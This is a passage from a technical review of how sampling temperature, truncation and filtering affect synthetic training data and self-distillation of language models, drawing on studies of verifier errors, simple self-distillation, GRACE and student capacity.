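Without noise, the check accepts only examples whose feature lies between −0.25 and 0.25, where the model's prediction is already close enough. These examples lie on the model's old line, so training on them gives a slope of 1.8 again. With some noise, a few values land near the truth by chance and pass the check, and training on them corrects the model. With a lot of noise, the accepted values are accurate but few.

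Sheen and Zhou proved a general version of this tradeoff. Suppose the noise is larger than both the tolerance and the model's typical error, the model updates all its coefficients, and enough of the m generated examples pass. Its remaining error is then, up to constant factors,

(d/n)(δ/σ)⁴ + dδσ/m

The starting model's error is about d/n. Doubling the noise divides the inherited error by 16 but doubles the sampling error, so an intermediate amount of noise is best. Generating more examples reduces the sampling error, which allows more noise. But if the noise is smaller than the tolerance, and the tolerance is smaller than the model's typical error, the remaining error stays near d/n however many examples the developer generates.

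If training updates only some of the coefficients, as parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods do, tightening the check's tolerance too far can increase the error.

They also tested the idea on real data, using a linear model that predicts how similar people will rate two sentences. They added noise to its predictions and accepted those close to the human scores. The error on new sentence pairs was lowest at an intermediate level of noise, even when every level used the same number of accepted examples.

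In this analysis, the check has access to the true answer, and the model improves because the accepted examples carry some of that information. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the generator adds much less information. The noise in the regression also spreads values evenly around a prediction, whereas a language model at a high temperature may produce many kinds of nonsense before the right answer. The result is a good reason to expect some randomness to help when the check is reliable, but it does not predict the best temperature.

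### Checks that accept wrong answers and reject right ones

An imperfect check becomes less useful as the temperature rises, because more of the samples are wrong. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of the samples are correct, less than 3% of the accepted answers are wrong. That share rises to 14% if 40% of the samples are correct, and to 49% if only 10% are.

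Software tests can be unreliable filters. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real software problems in which hidden tests decide whether a proposed fix is correct. Of 1,854 different fixes that passed the tests, they found that 26.1% were wrong, counting a fix as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked. Another 37.3% remained undecided.

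The tests also rejected correct fixes. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had at least one test that could fail a reasonable solution, for example by requiring an exact message that wasn't in the problem description. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the description, a model passed an average of 2.1 more times in eight tries. Solutions that resemble the original programmer's are more likely to pass tests like these, so filtering with them can remove some of the variety that a higher temperature was meant to add.

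It is less clear how much the errors harm the student. Training on audited tasks improved scores on two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points, mainly because the audit had removed tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong fixes made no detectable difference. These students trained by reinforcement learning, with the tests as the reward, so the effect could differ for a student that imitates accepted samples.

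Other checks have similar gaps. Comparing final answers does not show whether the reasoning was sound. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that rule-based checkers can reject equivalent answers and that superficial cues can sway model judges. Even the detailed check in *CoT-Factory* missed a fault. Student models trained on its reasoning got slightly worse at GAIA, a test for general assistants, partly because they sometimes failed to submit a final answer, whereas those trained on the original reasoning improved.

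### Accepted samples lean towards easy cases

If a generator solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, eight tries at each give about seven correct solutions to the easy problem and usually none to the hard one. The filtered dataset contains fewer hard problems than the developer started with, even if every accepted solution is correct. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) found this loss of hard problems in training data a model generated for itself, which also had shorter solutions and less unusual text than the original dataset.

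With the same number of tries for every problem, Tong and colleagues got a correct solution for 99.6% of the easiest problems in their collection but only 62.9% of the hardest. When they allowed more tries for harder problems, coverage of the hardest rose to 99.1%. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 590,000 examples from each approach. It solved 39.7% of test problems after training on the data from equal tries, and 46.6% after training on the data that deliberately favored hard problems.

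Keeping every accepted answer can make the imbalance worse. Lee and Liang's average gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points when they trained on all accepted answers instead of one per question. They suggest, among other reasons, that questions with many accepted answers got too much weight.

### Writing with no right answer

A check can test whether a restaurant review is coherent and fits its label, but no reference answer shows whether a customer would realistically write it. A model has to judge that, and its ratings may not match real data. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that a judge rated an instruction-tuned model's repetitive reviews above real ones. A filter based on such ratings could remove unusual complaints along with the gibberish.

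Chung and colleagues had little success removing bad texts from their classification datasets, but replacing wrong labels helped a great deal. Filtering also cannot add a missing topic. If the generator never writes reviews about billing errors, the filtered dataset will not contain any.

For open-ended writing, a filter is safest when it removes only obvious failures, such as incoherent or off-topic text. If recall falls after filtering, the filter is probably removing realistic variety as well as errors.

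## Does the training data need to be correct?

Developers filter generated data because they expect wrong examples to make the student worse. They have less reason to expect this when the student and the generator are the same model. The model already makes such mistakes at some rate, so training on them need not make it worse, and the sampling settings may improve its output.

The main evidence comes from simple self-distillation, a method Zhang and colleagues at Apple published in April 2026. A model writes solutions to programming problems at a chosen temperature and truncation, then trains on them without anyone checking whether they work.

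### Training on unchecked programs

The team sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. Their only filter removed empty responses and single-line stubs. They fine-tuned the model on the rest, then tested it with ten attempts at each of the 131 problems in LiveCodeBench v6, which date from early 2025. The table gives the share of attempts that solved the problem. "Thinking" models write out long reasoning before they answer.

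| Model | Sampling of the training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | T = 0.8, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | T = 1.6, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | T = 1.6, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | T = 1.1, top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | 54.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | T = 1.2, top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
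| GPT-OSS-20B | T = 1.2, no truncation | 69.1% | 74.4% |

With 131 problems, any one model could gain two or three points by luck. But all six also improved on an older set of 374 problems, where Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 45.8% to 54.3%.

That model gained most on hard problems, from 18.3% to 33.6%. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, so the improvement did not come only from repeating one solution more often. The other Qwen models also gained more over five attempts than over one, while Llama and GPT-OSS gained less.

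Choosing a better temperature for the original model would not have matched the gain from training. Across the temperatures that Zhang and colleagues tried, the untrained Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5%, at least 11.8 points below the trained version. The trained version of the smaller instruct model scored 5.8 points above the original at its best temperature, but the gap was only 2.2 and 1.1 points for the two Qwen thinking models.

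The evidence for GPT-OSS and Llama is weaker because they were tested with different sampling settings before and after training. GPT-OSS, for example, ran without truncation before training and with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95 afterwards. Some of its 5.3-point gain may come from that change.

### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues call a position in a program a lock if it usually needs one particular value, as after "if n ==". A fork is a position with several good options, such as the start of a function, where a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure could each lead to a working solution. A low temperature keeps the model accurate at locks but makes it take the same branch at nearly every fork. Raising the temperature varies the branches it takes but also makes it choose wrong tokens at locks.

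Training can treat locks and forks differently even when the sampling settings are the same throughout, because truncation keeps fewer tokens where the model is more certain. Take two choices from earlier examples. At the lock, the expected token has a probability of 0.995 and 50,000 others share the rest. The fork has four tokens. Sampling at T = 1.6 with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8 gives the student these targets:

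| Token | Original model | Student's target |
|---|---|---|
| Lock: expected token | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| Lock: all others together | 0.005 | 0 |
| Fork: A | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Fork: B | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Fork: C | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Fork: D | 0.02 | 0 |

The target distribution becomes more concentrated on the expected token at the lock. At the fork, it loses the least likely token and spreads more evenly over the rest. Without truncation, the same temperature would reduce the expected token's target probability at the lock to 0.32.

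Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit this account. After training, its most likely tokens held more of the total probability. But when Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature at test time, more tokens remained after truncation than in the original model, where usually only one remained. Training had made the model more responsive to temperature where more than one token was still plausible.

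Other researchers have since adopted the distinction. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) identifies locks and forks in solutions to 60 mathematics problems by counting the tokens that remain after top-p filtering at 0.8 and measuring how evenly the probability is spread among them.

### A toy model

Zhang and colleagues also built a toy model small enough to calculate exactly. It makes five choices in a row (a starting choice, one fork and three locks) from a vocabulary of 16 tokens, and it fails if any choice is wrong.

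At the start, two tokens lead to success, but the most likely token, with a probability of 33%, is not one of them. At the fork, the right token has a probability of 15% and ranks second, behind a wrong one with 28%. At each lock, the right token has a probability of 75%, and 15 wrong ones share the remaining 25%.

The student learned from the toy model's own distribution at T = 0.9 with a top-p of 0.85. Only two tokens survived at each lock, and the right one rose to 94.8%. Five survived at the fork, where the right one rose slightly, to 16.9%. The team then looked for the best temperature for each model, with top-p fixed at 0.8. The chances of a right choice at that temperature are:

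| | Original | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Best temperature | 0.64 | 2.09 |
| Start | 47% | 60% |
| Fork | 17.8% | 22.9% |
| Each lock | 100% | 100% |
| All five choices | 8.3% | 13.8% |

Neither model makes mistakes at the locks, because a top-p of 0.8 keeps only the right token as long as that token has at least 80% of the probability. The right token stays above this threshold up to a temperature between 0.9 and 1 in the original model, and up to about 2.1 in the student. The student can therefore be sampled at a much higher temperature, which makes its choices at the start and the fork more even.

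The toy model shows that the mechanism can work, but its numbers favor the method. The most likely token is wrong at both the start and the fork, so making the probabilities more even at those points helps. If the most likely token were right, as it often is in practice, raising the temperature would hurt. The gain also depends on top-p. It was 5.4 points at a top-p of 0.8, the largest gain among the six values tested, and only 1.4 points at 0.9.

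The student's data was also slightly cooler than the original distribution. In the toy model, the benefit during training came from truncation, and the high temperature was used only at test time.

### What the loss rewards

The student trains with the ordinary loss, which rewards it for giving high probability to the sampled tokens. Zhang and colleagues show that at each position this loss splits into three parts and a constant:

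L = −log K + (1 − T) H_{1/T}(p_S) + T · KL(q ‖ p_{S,T}) + constant

S is the set of tokens that survived truncation, and K is the total probability the student gives to them. The student's probabilities within S, rescaled to sum to 1, are p_S, and p_{S,T} is the same distribution tempered at T. The sampler's distribution is q. H is the Rényi entropy, a relative of ordinary entropy:

H_α(p) = log(Σ p^α) / (1 − α)

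The student lowers the −log K part by moving probability from the discarded tokens to the surviving ones, which removes the tail. The entropy part has a negative coefficient when T is above 1, so the student lowers its loss by spreading probability more evenly over the surviving tokens. When T is below 1, the student lowers its loss by concentrating probability among them. The divergence part keeps the student close to the original model's relative probabilities for those tokens. At a lock where only one token survives, the entropy and divergence parts are zero, so the loss only trains the student to remove the tail.

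At T = 1 without truncation, the student has nothing to learn from the data. K is already 1, the entropy term has a coefficient of zero, and the divergence is zero because the student starts out identical to the generator. Training on a finite sample still changes the model slightly, but in no consistent direction.

This explains why wrong programs don't necessarily do harm. If a model solves 42% of problems, 58% of its solutions are wrong, and training on an unaltered sample of them teaches it to make mistakes at the same rate. Any consistent change in that rate must come from the temperature and truncation, which don't depend on whether a program works.

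### Does the model need to be trained at all?

Zhang and colleagues argue that no setting of temperature, top-k and top-p can match the trained model. They prove that applying these three steps, in any order, always keeps some number of the most likely tokens and raises their probabilities to a common power. A setting that spreads probability more evenly where several tokens are reasonable therefore also does so where only one is right.

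The proof covers samplers that apply temperature and truncation once each. If the student has learned its target perfectly, as the theory assumes, a developer could get the same distribution from the original model by applying both steps twice, first with the training settings and then, on the remaining tokens, with the test settings. Zhang and colleagues do not test such a sampler. If it matched the student, the benefit would come from better sampling, and training would only store its effect in the model. If the student did better, it must have learned something the theory leaves out.

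They consider choosing which tokens to keep before applying temperature, as some newer samplers do. They object that the original model's probabilities would still determine which tokens are kept, so a useful branch could be permanently lost. But their training data has the same problem, because it also comes from that model.

### The two temperatures multiply

A student trained on flattened text gives flattened probabilities, and raising the temperature at test time flattens them again. Without truncation, the two temperatures multiply, because

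(p^(1/T₁))^(1/T₂) = p^(1/(T₁T₂))

A student trained on data sampled at T = 2 and tested at 0.6 should therefore behave like the original model at 1.2.

Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-30B-Instruct on untruncated samples generated at five temperatures from 0.5 to 2, then tested them at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. A curve based only on the product of the training and test temperatures accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, and it peaked where the product was near 1.2. A developer who raises the training temperature should therefore usually lower the test temperature, and comparisons that hold either temperature fixed can mislead.

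Students trained on truncated samples did well over a wider range of products and reached higher scores. The best in this grid trained on samples drawn at T = 2 with a top-k of 10 and scored 49.7% at a test temperature of 1.1, up from the original 42.4%. These runs were shorter than the main experiment, which helps explain why none reached 55.3%.

If learning were perfect, the untruncated students could at best match the original model at the corresponding temperature and truncation. The multiplication rule therefore cannot explain why a student would outperform a well-tuned original model.

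### Training on gibberish

In the harshest test of whether correctness matters, Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at T = 2 without truncation and kept all of them. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and many began sensibly and then turned into a jumble of languages.

The training loss rose to 11.29, close to the 11.9 expected from a model that guessed evenly among 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen's vocabulary, so most of the training text was close to random. Yet after training, the model solved 48.1% of problems, up from 42.4%, and its chance of success within five attempts rose from 53.5% to 64.0%.

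The 48.1% score is the best of 100 combinations of training checkpoint and test temperature, all scored on the same 131 problems, so it probably overstates the gain somewhat. But 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original score, and several with similar settings to the best one scored within a point or two of it.

One likely reason the nonsense does no harm is that most of it comes after earlier nonsense. Once a sample has derailed, the rest of it trains the student to continue derailed text, which matters little while the student's own text stays coherent. The student would then learn what is useful from the part of each sample before the first bad token. Training on those openings alone would test this explanation, but the paper includes no such experiment.

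The student's own text stayed coherent because every test used a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. Training at T = 2 without truncation also makes very unlikely tokens more probable. At a test temperature of 0.9, which gave the best score, a student that had learned its data perfectly would behave like the original model at T = 1.8. The expected token in the earlier lock example would have a probability of only 13%. Keeping the 20 most likely tokens removes nearly all the probability on other tokens, and top-p removes the rest. Even with both limits, the student fell below the original model's score at a test temperature of 1.3.

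In theory, the original model at T = 1.8 with the same top-k and top-p should do as well as this student, but the team does not report that comparison. Their temperature sweep of the original model used its recommended top-p of 0.8. The best product here is also well above the peak of 1.2 in the grid. The student may not have fully learned the flattened probabilities, which would make its effective temperature lower than calculated.

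The experiment shows that most of the training examples need not be correct, or even be programs. Training only on correct solutions might still work better, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### When unchecked samples made a model worse

In Lee and Liang's study of models that check their own answers, training Qwen3-4B on unchecked programs lowered its scores on both test versions of LiveCodeBench. The model also lost 1.9 points on an older version they used to choose checkpoints. They cite simple self-distillation as the closest earlier work but do not rerun it.

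In the table, the first two models come from Zhang and colleagues and the last from Lee and Liang. The two studies differ in almost every setting that could affect the results. Their test versions have the same names but cover slightly different months.

| | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Truncation | top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | top-p 0.95 |
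| Length limit, in tokens | about 128,000 | about 128,000 | 32,768 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.00002 |
| Examples processed in training | 80,000 | 9,600 | up to 256,000 |
| Test temperature | 1.1 | 0.7 | not given separately |
| Change on version 5 | +11.4 | +3.5 | −2.1 |
| Change on version 6 | +7.5 | +3.3 | −1.1 |

Sampling temperature could easily explain why Lee and Liang's model missed out on a large gain. At T = 0.8 with a top-p of 0.95, the target at the earlier lock is still 1.00 for the expected token. At the fork, the targets for A, B and C become 0.78, 0.16 and 0.05, so the student learns to explore less than before. If Lee and Liang also tested at 0.8, the product of the two temperatures was 0.64, well below the best value of about 1.2 in the Apple grid.

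It explains an actual loss less well. Llama-3.1-8B was also trained on samples drawn at temperature 0.8, and it improved by 3.5 points on version 6 and 0.8 points on version 5. However, its truncation was tighter, and its test settings had also changed.

The amount of training may matter more. Lee and Liang used a peak learning rate four times that of the instruct model and processed up to three times as many training examples. They had only 9,168 programming questions, so with one answer per question, a full run would go through the data about 28 times, compared with about 8 times for the Apple instruct models and once for the thinking models. With that much repetition, a model can start to memorize individual samples, including their mistakes, so the argument that its own errors cancel out no longer applies.

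Their results in other subjects fit this explanation. Training on unchecked answers raised the same model's scores by 3.0 and 1.7 points on two mathematics tests and by 5.3 and 1.2 points on two science tests. A full run would repeat the 53,125 mathematics questions only about 5 times and the 26,041 science questions only about 10 times. But the subjects differ in many other ways, and picking the best checkpoint may have stopped some runs before the repetition did damage.

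The length limit could also have contributed. Lee and Liang discarded answers with unfinished reasoning, which would remove more of the long solutions that hard problems need. The loss may also be partly chance, since one of their checked datasets lowered both scores too.

The two studies therefore contradict each other less directly than their summaries suggest. The lower temperature is a good explanation for the missing gain, and heavy repetition is a plausible one for the loss, but neither study varied both temperature and repetition. Repeating Lee and Liang's run at T = 1.6 with a top-k of 20 would test the first explanation, and repeating it with fewer passes would test the second.

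### Later tests

No independent group appears to have repeated the Apple experiment with the same models and settings. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *UniSD*, where they used simple self-distillation as a baseline for their own method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on six tasks.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP) | 70.8% | 72.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 80.5% | 81.1% |
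| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.0% | 33.7% |
| School science (ScienceQA) | 81.5% | 80.8% |
| Common sense (CoS-E) | 81.9% | 79.9% |
| Use of software tools (ToolAlpaca) | 61.8% | 55.9% |
| Average | 67.9% | 67.3% |

Both programming scores rose, but the HumanEval gain is only one problem out of 164. The average fell slightly, mostly because of tool use, where an answer counts as correct only if the action and all its details match exactly.

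The test had little chance of reproducing the large gains, because Jin and colleagues used greedy decoding. Temperature and truncation never change which token is most likely, so a student that learned its target perfectly would give the same greedy answers as before. The benefit that Zhang and colleagues describe, more room to explore at forks, appears only when the model samples.

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, tried another way of learning from unchecked text. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model attempts a software task, writes an explanation of what went right or wrong, and trains only on the explanation, which is not filtered for quality. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. It reached the same score whether or not it saw the final verdict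 on each attempt before writing the explanation. But the agent also runs its own tests during an attempt, so its explanations can contain information the model did not start with, whereas self-distillation on plain samples has no source of new information.

Results differ on whether checking helps. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), another study of code self-distillation, the model improved only when trained on programs that passed the strictest check. Checking only that a program builds was not enough.

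*UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for an image generator that learns from its own corrected prompts. The generator's score for matching prompts rose from 13.45 to 37.94 when it accepted the corrections without checking them, and to 39.37 when it first checked each correction by generating and testing a new picture. The unchecked version was ahead at some earlier points in training, and the comparison used a single random seed, so the final difference of 1.43 may mean little.

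### When wrong examples do teach mistakes

The case for ignoring errors depends on the generator and the student being the same model. A separate student doesn't already make the generator's mistakes, so it can learn them from the data. This is why correcting GPT-3's labels helped the BERT classifiers so much in Chung and colleagues' experiments. Self-distillation also adds no outside information. It can make a solution that the model already finds occasionally more frequent, but it can't correct a fact the model has wrong.

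Training a model on its own output for one kind of task can still teach it habits that hurt its performance on others. After training only on programming, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, often because it answered with a block of code instead of a number. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on AIME and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell commands. Both 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their original scores on all of these tests. Checking whether the programs worked would not have prevented the losses, because even a correct program is the wrong kind of answer to a mathematics question. A developer who trains a small model this way should test it on other tasks, and could add some of the model's own answers to those tasks to the training data.

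## How the best temperature depends on the student and the dataset

The best temperature can differ between students, even when they learn the same task from the same generator. Extra randomness is less risky with a large student, which can fit rare patterns that a small one cannot, and with a large dataset, where scattered errors can cancel out.

The restaurant example shows the effect of dataset size. Temperature again acts on the choice among four topics, from slow service (0.70 at T = 1) to billing errors (0.02). Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong at T = 0.5 and 30% at T = 2. For each topic, the student predicts the more common of two labels in its training data, and it guesses if there is a tie or no example. Its expected accuracy on real reviews, whose topics follow the original probabilities, is:

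| Training reviews | All topics, T = 0.5 | All topics, T = 2 | Billing errors, T = 0.5 | Billing errors, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 79% | 50% | 62% |
| 100 | 98% | 99% | 53% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The low temperature is much better with ten reviews, because wrong labels are the main problem. With 100 or more, the errors mostly cancel, and the topics missing from the low-temperature student's data matter more. This imaginary student can learn every topic, but a real one with too few parameters would gain less from the rare topics.

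### Choosing a temperature from the student's gradients

*In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained small students on solutions from 15 teachers, each sampled at eight temperatures from 0.3 to 1. Three students with one or two billion parameters learned grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned competition mathematics (MATH). Each teacher wrote 16 solutions per problem, and the main experiments did not filter out the wrong ones.

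With each of two Qwen teachers, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on GSM8K rose with temperature and then fell. It peaked at T = 0.8 with the 3-billion-parameter teacher but at 0.4 with the 1.5-billion-parameter one, possibly because the smaller teacher starts making mistakes at a lower temperature. The teacher in Cui and colleagues' pilot started making mistakes somewhere between 0.75 and 1.

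Testing the students at T = 1 may also have lowered both optimal training temperatures. Training and test temperatures roughly multiply, so a cooler test might have favored warmer training data.

Finding such a peak by trial means training a student at every temperature. Panigrahi and colleagues propose a score that takes less computation, called GRACE, which uses the student's gradients before any training. A gradient describes how a small change in each of the student's parameters would affect its loss on one example. The method computes gradients for four solutions to each of 512 problems, which takes about ten minutes on one GPU, and compresses each gradient to 512 numbers.

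They compare GRACE with two simpler measures. G-Vendi tracks diversity. The software scales every gradient to the same length, finds the share λ_j that lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and computes the entropy

G-Vendi = −Σ_j λ_j log λ_j

A high G-Vendi value means that the examples would change the student in many different ways. G-Norm is the average squared length of the gradients, and a high value means that the examples fit the student poorly. Both measures tended to rise with temperature, so selecting for high G-Vendi would favor the hottest data, selecting for low G-Norm would favor the coolest, and neither could identify a best temperature in between.

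Comparing teachers by diversity can also be very misleading. An untrained student that served as its own teacher had the highest G-Vendi because its answers were close to random, but training on them gave an accuracy of only 4%.

GRACE combines the two ideas. It splits the problems into ten parts and measures the gradients h in each part against the directions u_j and shares λ_j from the other nine:

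GRACE = average over examples of Σ_j (h · u_j)² / (λ_j + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower is better. Suppose 90% of the other gradients lie along one direction and 10% along another. Ignoring ε, a gradient of length 1 adds about 1.1 to the sum if it points along the common direction and 10 if it points along the rare one. Raising the temperature makes gradients longer, which worsens the score, but it also adds examples along rare directions, which makes each gradient there less costly.

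For the two Qwen teachers, GRACE selected temperatures of 0.9 and 0.5, each one step above the best. As temperature varied, GRACE's correlation with student accuracy averaged 0.75 across all the teachers, compared with 0.59 for G-Vendi. G-Norm's correlation was −0.53, so it usually ranked worse temperatures above better ones.

Panigrahi and colleagues do not report how much accuracy a developer loses by using GRACE to choose only the temperature. When they used it to choose both the teacher and the temperature, the Llama students scored 0.3 percentage points below the best available result on GSM8K and 3.9 points below it on MATH. The loss on MATH is large enough that a developer might still want to train students at two or three temperatures near the suggested one.

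The theory behind the score is also incomplete. It relates GRACE to a bound on how well a student generalizes after a single training step, but GRACE had little correlation with the students' loss after full training. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the teacher's accuracy predicted student performance better (0.82) than GRACE did (0.56).

### What a small student can absorb

In GRACE's experiments, the most accurate teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama student to 44.5% on GSM8K, 7.7 points below the best result. This kind of problem is called the capacity gap, which *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) defines as distillation that falls short when the teacher is much more capable than the student. The paper treats the gap's importance in practice as an open question.

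Yan and colleagues think a similar limit applies to temperature. Their high-temperature samples covered more of the teacher's distribution but included rare patterns, and possibly noise, that they expected a small student to struggle with. So they trained their 4-billion-parameter student first on samples drawn at T = 0.6 and then on samples drawn at T = 1. The table compares this schedule with single temperatures on AIME.

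| Teacher | Training solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 50,000 at T = 0.6 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50,000 at T = 1 | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100,000 at T = 1 | 83.1% | 78.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50,000 at T = 0.6, then 50,000 at T = 1 | 85.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 25,000 at T = 0.6 | 79.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 25,000 at T = 1 | 82.9% | 70.2% |
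| Qwen3-Next-80B | 25,000 at T = 0.6, then 25,000 at T = 1 | 83.1% | 73.1% |

Doubling the T = 1 data from gpt-oss-120b added nothing on the 2024 problems and 2.8 points on the 2025 ones. Yan and colleagues conclude that the student's capacity had become the bottleneck. The schedule scored 2.1 and 2.4 points higher with the same total amount of data, but each year's competition has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to less than one problem. There is no equal-data comparison for the Qwen teacher, so its schedule may have done better partly because the student trained on twice as many solutions.

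A second experiment mixed mathematics, programming and science. With equal data, the schedule beat T = 1 by 1.7 points on AIME 2025 and 1.0 on science questions, but trailed by 0.3 on programming. The gains are fairly consistent but small. No comparison run shuffled the two temperatures together or reversed their order, so the benefit could come from the mixture rather than from starting with easier text.

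A fairer test of capacity would give students of several sizes the same choice of data. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) ran nearly this test in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, but did not vary temperature. They collected answers to competition mathematics problems from two teachers, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B. For each problem, they kept either the answer that was most likely under the student model before training or the one that was least likely. The table shows how many percentage points higher students trained on the likely answers scored than those trained on the unlikely ones, averaged over ten tests.

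| Student size | Lead after one pass | Lead after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| 3 billion | 10.9 | 6.6 |
| 4 billion | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| 7 billion | 7.6 | −1.0 |
| 8 billion | 4.0 | −1.5 |

After one pass through the data, every student did better when trained on likely answers. After five passes, the two largest students did slightly better with unlikely ones, so the best temperature may also depend on how long the student trains. When trained on unlikely answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter student could repeat the question and then loop on a wrong answer, while the 7-billion-parameter one finished its reasoning.

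The comparison has weaknesses. The students differ in more than size, since one had special mathematical training and two belong to a newer generation. All of them are Qwen models, so the likely answers probably came mostly from the Qwen teacher and the unlikely ones from Gemma. Each score is the best of up to 20 saved versions of the student, so leads of a point or so are hard to trust.

Dang and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear model. If w₀ is the student's starting parameters and w* the teacher's, training ends at

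ŵ = w₀ + P(w* − w₀)

where P keeps only the part of the difference that the data reveals and the student can represent. Wider data reveals more of the teacher, but a small student can use only some of it. In this model, extra variety can be useless to a small student but never harmful, because the teacher's labels contain no errors. The damage that small students suffer in practice must have another cause, such as noise or too little training.

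Yan and colleagues found that a small student can benefit from some unlikely text. They selected solutions rich in sentences to which the teacher assigned much higher probability than the student did. Trained on 50,000 such solutions sampled at T = 1, the student scored 85.0% and 79.2%, about matching or beating its scores with twice as many random solutions. These sentences are unfamiliar to the student but likely under the teacher's distribution. A higher temperature also produces text that is unlikely under the student's distribution, but much of it is unlikely under the teacher's too, and that part is more often wrong.

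Raising τ, the temperature inside the distillation loss, is another way to pass on a teacher's less likely choices. In *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, raising τ from 1 to 3.5 increased a small GPT-2 student's average score for overlap with reference answers from 16.95 to 21.24. This result doesn't justify sampling at T = 3.5, because τ is not the sampling temperature.

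### When real examples are scarce

The restaurant example is consistent with what Borchers and colleagues found when they added GPT-4o's replies to 51 human-graded replies. Gains were steadier at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.5 than at 0.7 and 1, but they ended sooner.

The study's best AUC was 0.774, at T = 0.5, but this was probably not a significant improvement on the baseline of 0.744. It was also the highest of about 40 results on the same test replies, so luck probably inflated it. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer 0.5 to nearby temperatures.

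Filtering did not help either. GPT-4o graded its own replies, and the team removed the 4% whose grade disagreed with the intended label. The best AUC fell by 0.008 to 0.766, and the classifier reached it after 100 replies instead of 200. Filtering may have removed some unusual but valid replies, though the drop is too small to tell.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, conclude that moderately diverse generated data helps when labeled data is scarce, while highly diverse data hurts. They varied diversity by replacing some generated questions about long documents with paraphrases of others, and by changing the number of topics in the prompts for five-sentence stories. They did not use temperature for this. They generated only one output from each context, and they argue that temperature is linked to diversity only across repeated generations from the same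 context.

The study fine-tuned student models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and measured their loss on real text. In the question task, it started with 2,204 real examples and added generated ones. The students improved at first, but the 1-billion-parameter model got worse once generated data made up about 80% of the total. Less diverse generated examples helped that model more than more diverse ones did.

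In experiments that trained only on generated questions and varied the dataset size, the 124-million-parameter model got worse as diversity increased, while the 1-billion-parameter model improved and then declined. The paraphrasing method changes the number of near-copies without deliberately adding errors, so this is fairly direct evidence that a small student can struggle with variety itself. Raising the temperature would also add errors, so it would probably hurt such a student at least as much.

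The story task does not support the same conclusion. Adding generated stories to 2,000 real ones made the students worse, but distribution shift is a more likely cause than high diversity. The generated stories' estimated KL divergence from real stories was between 2.5 and 3.0, compared with about 0.01 or less for the questions. When students trained only on generated stories, more diverse sets gave a lower loss.

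With little data, the choice of teacher can matter more than either kind of temperature. *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026) describes an image-classification experiment in which researchers randomly discarded 90% of the training images. A student reached 63.7% accuracy with a narrow teacher network but at most 47.3% with one eight times as wide, even after the researchers tuned τ separately for each teacher.

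### When the generated dataset is large

Developers generating millions of examples have more reason to raise the temperature, because as a dataset grows, more of the new examples are near-copies of earlier ones. Kurakin and colleagues found that the default temperature of 1 worked best for their movie reviews, but they suggest a higher one if a very large dataset needs more diversity. They did not test this at that scale.

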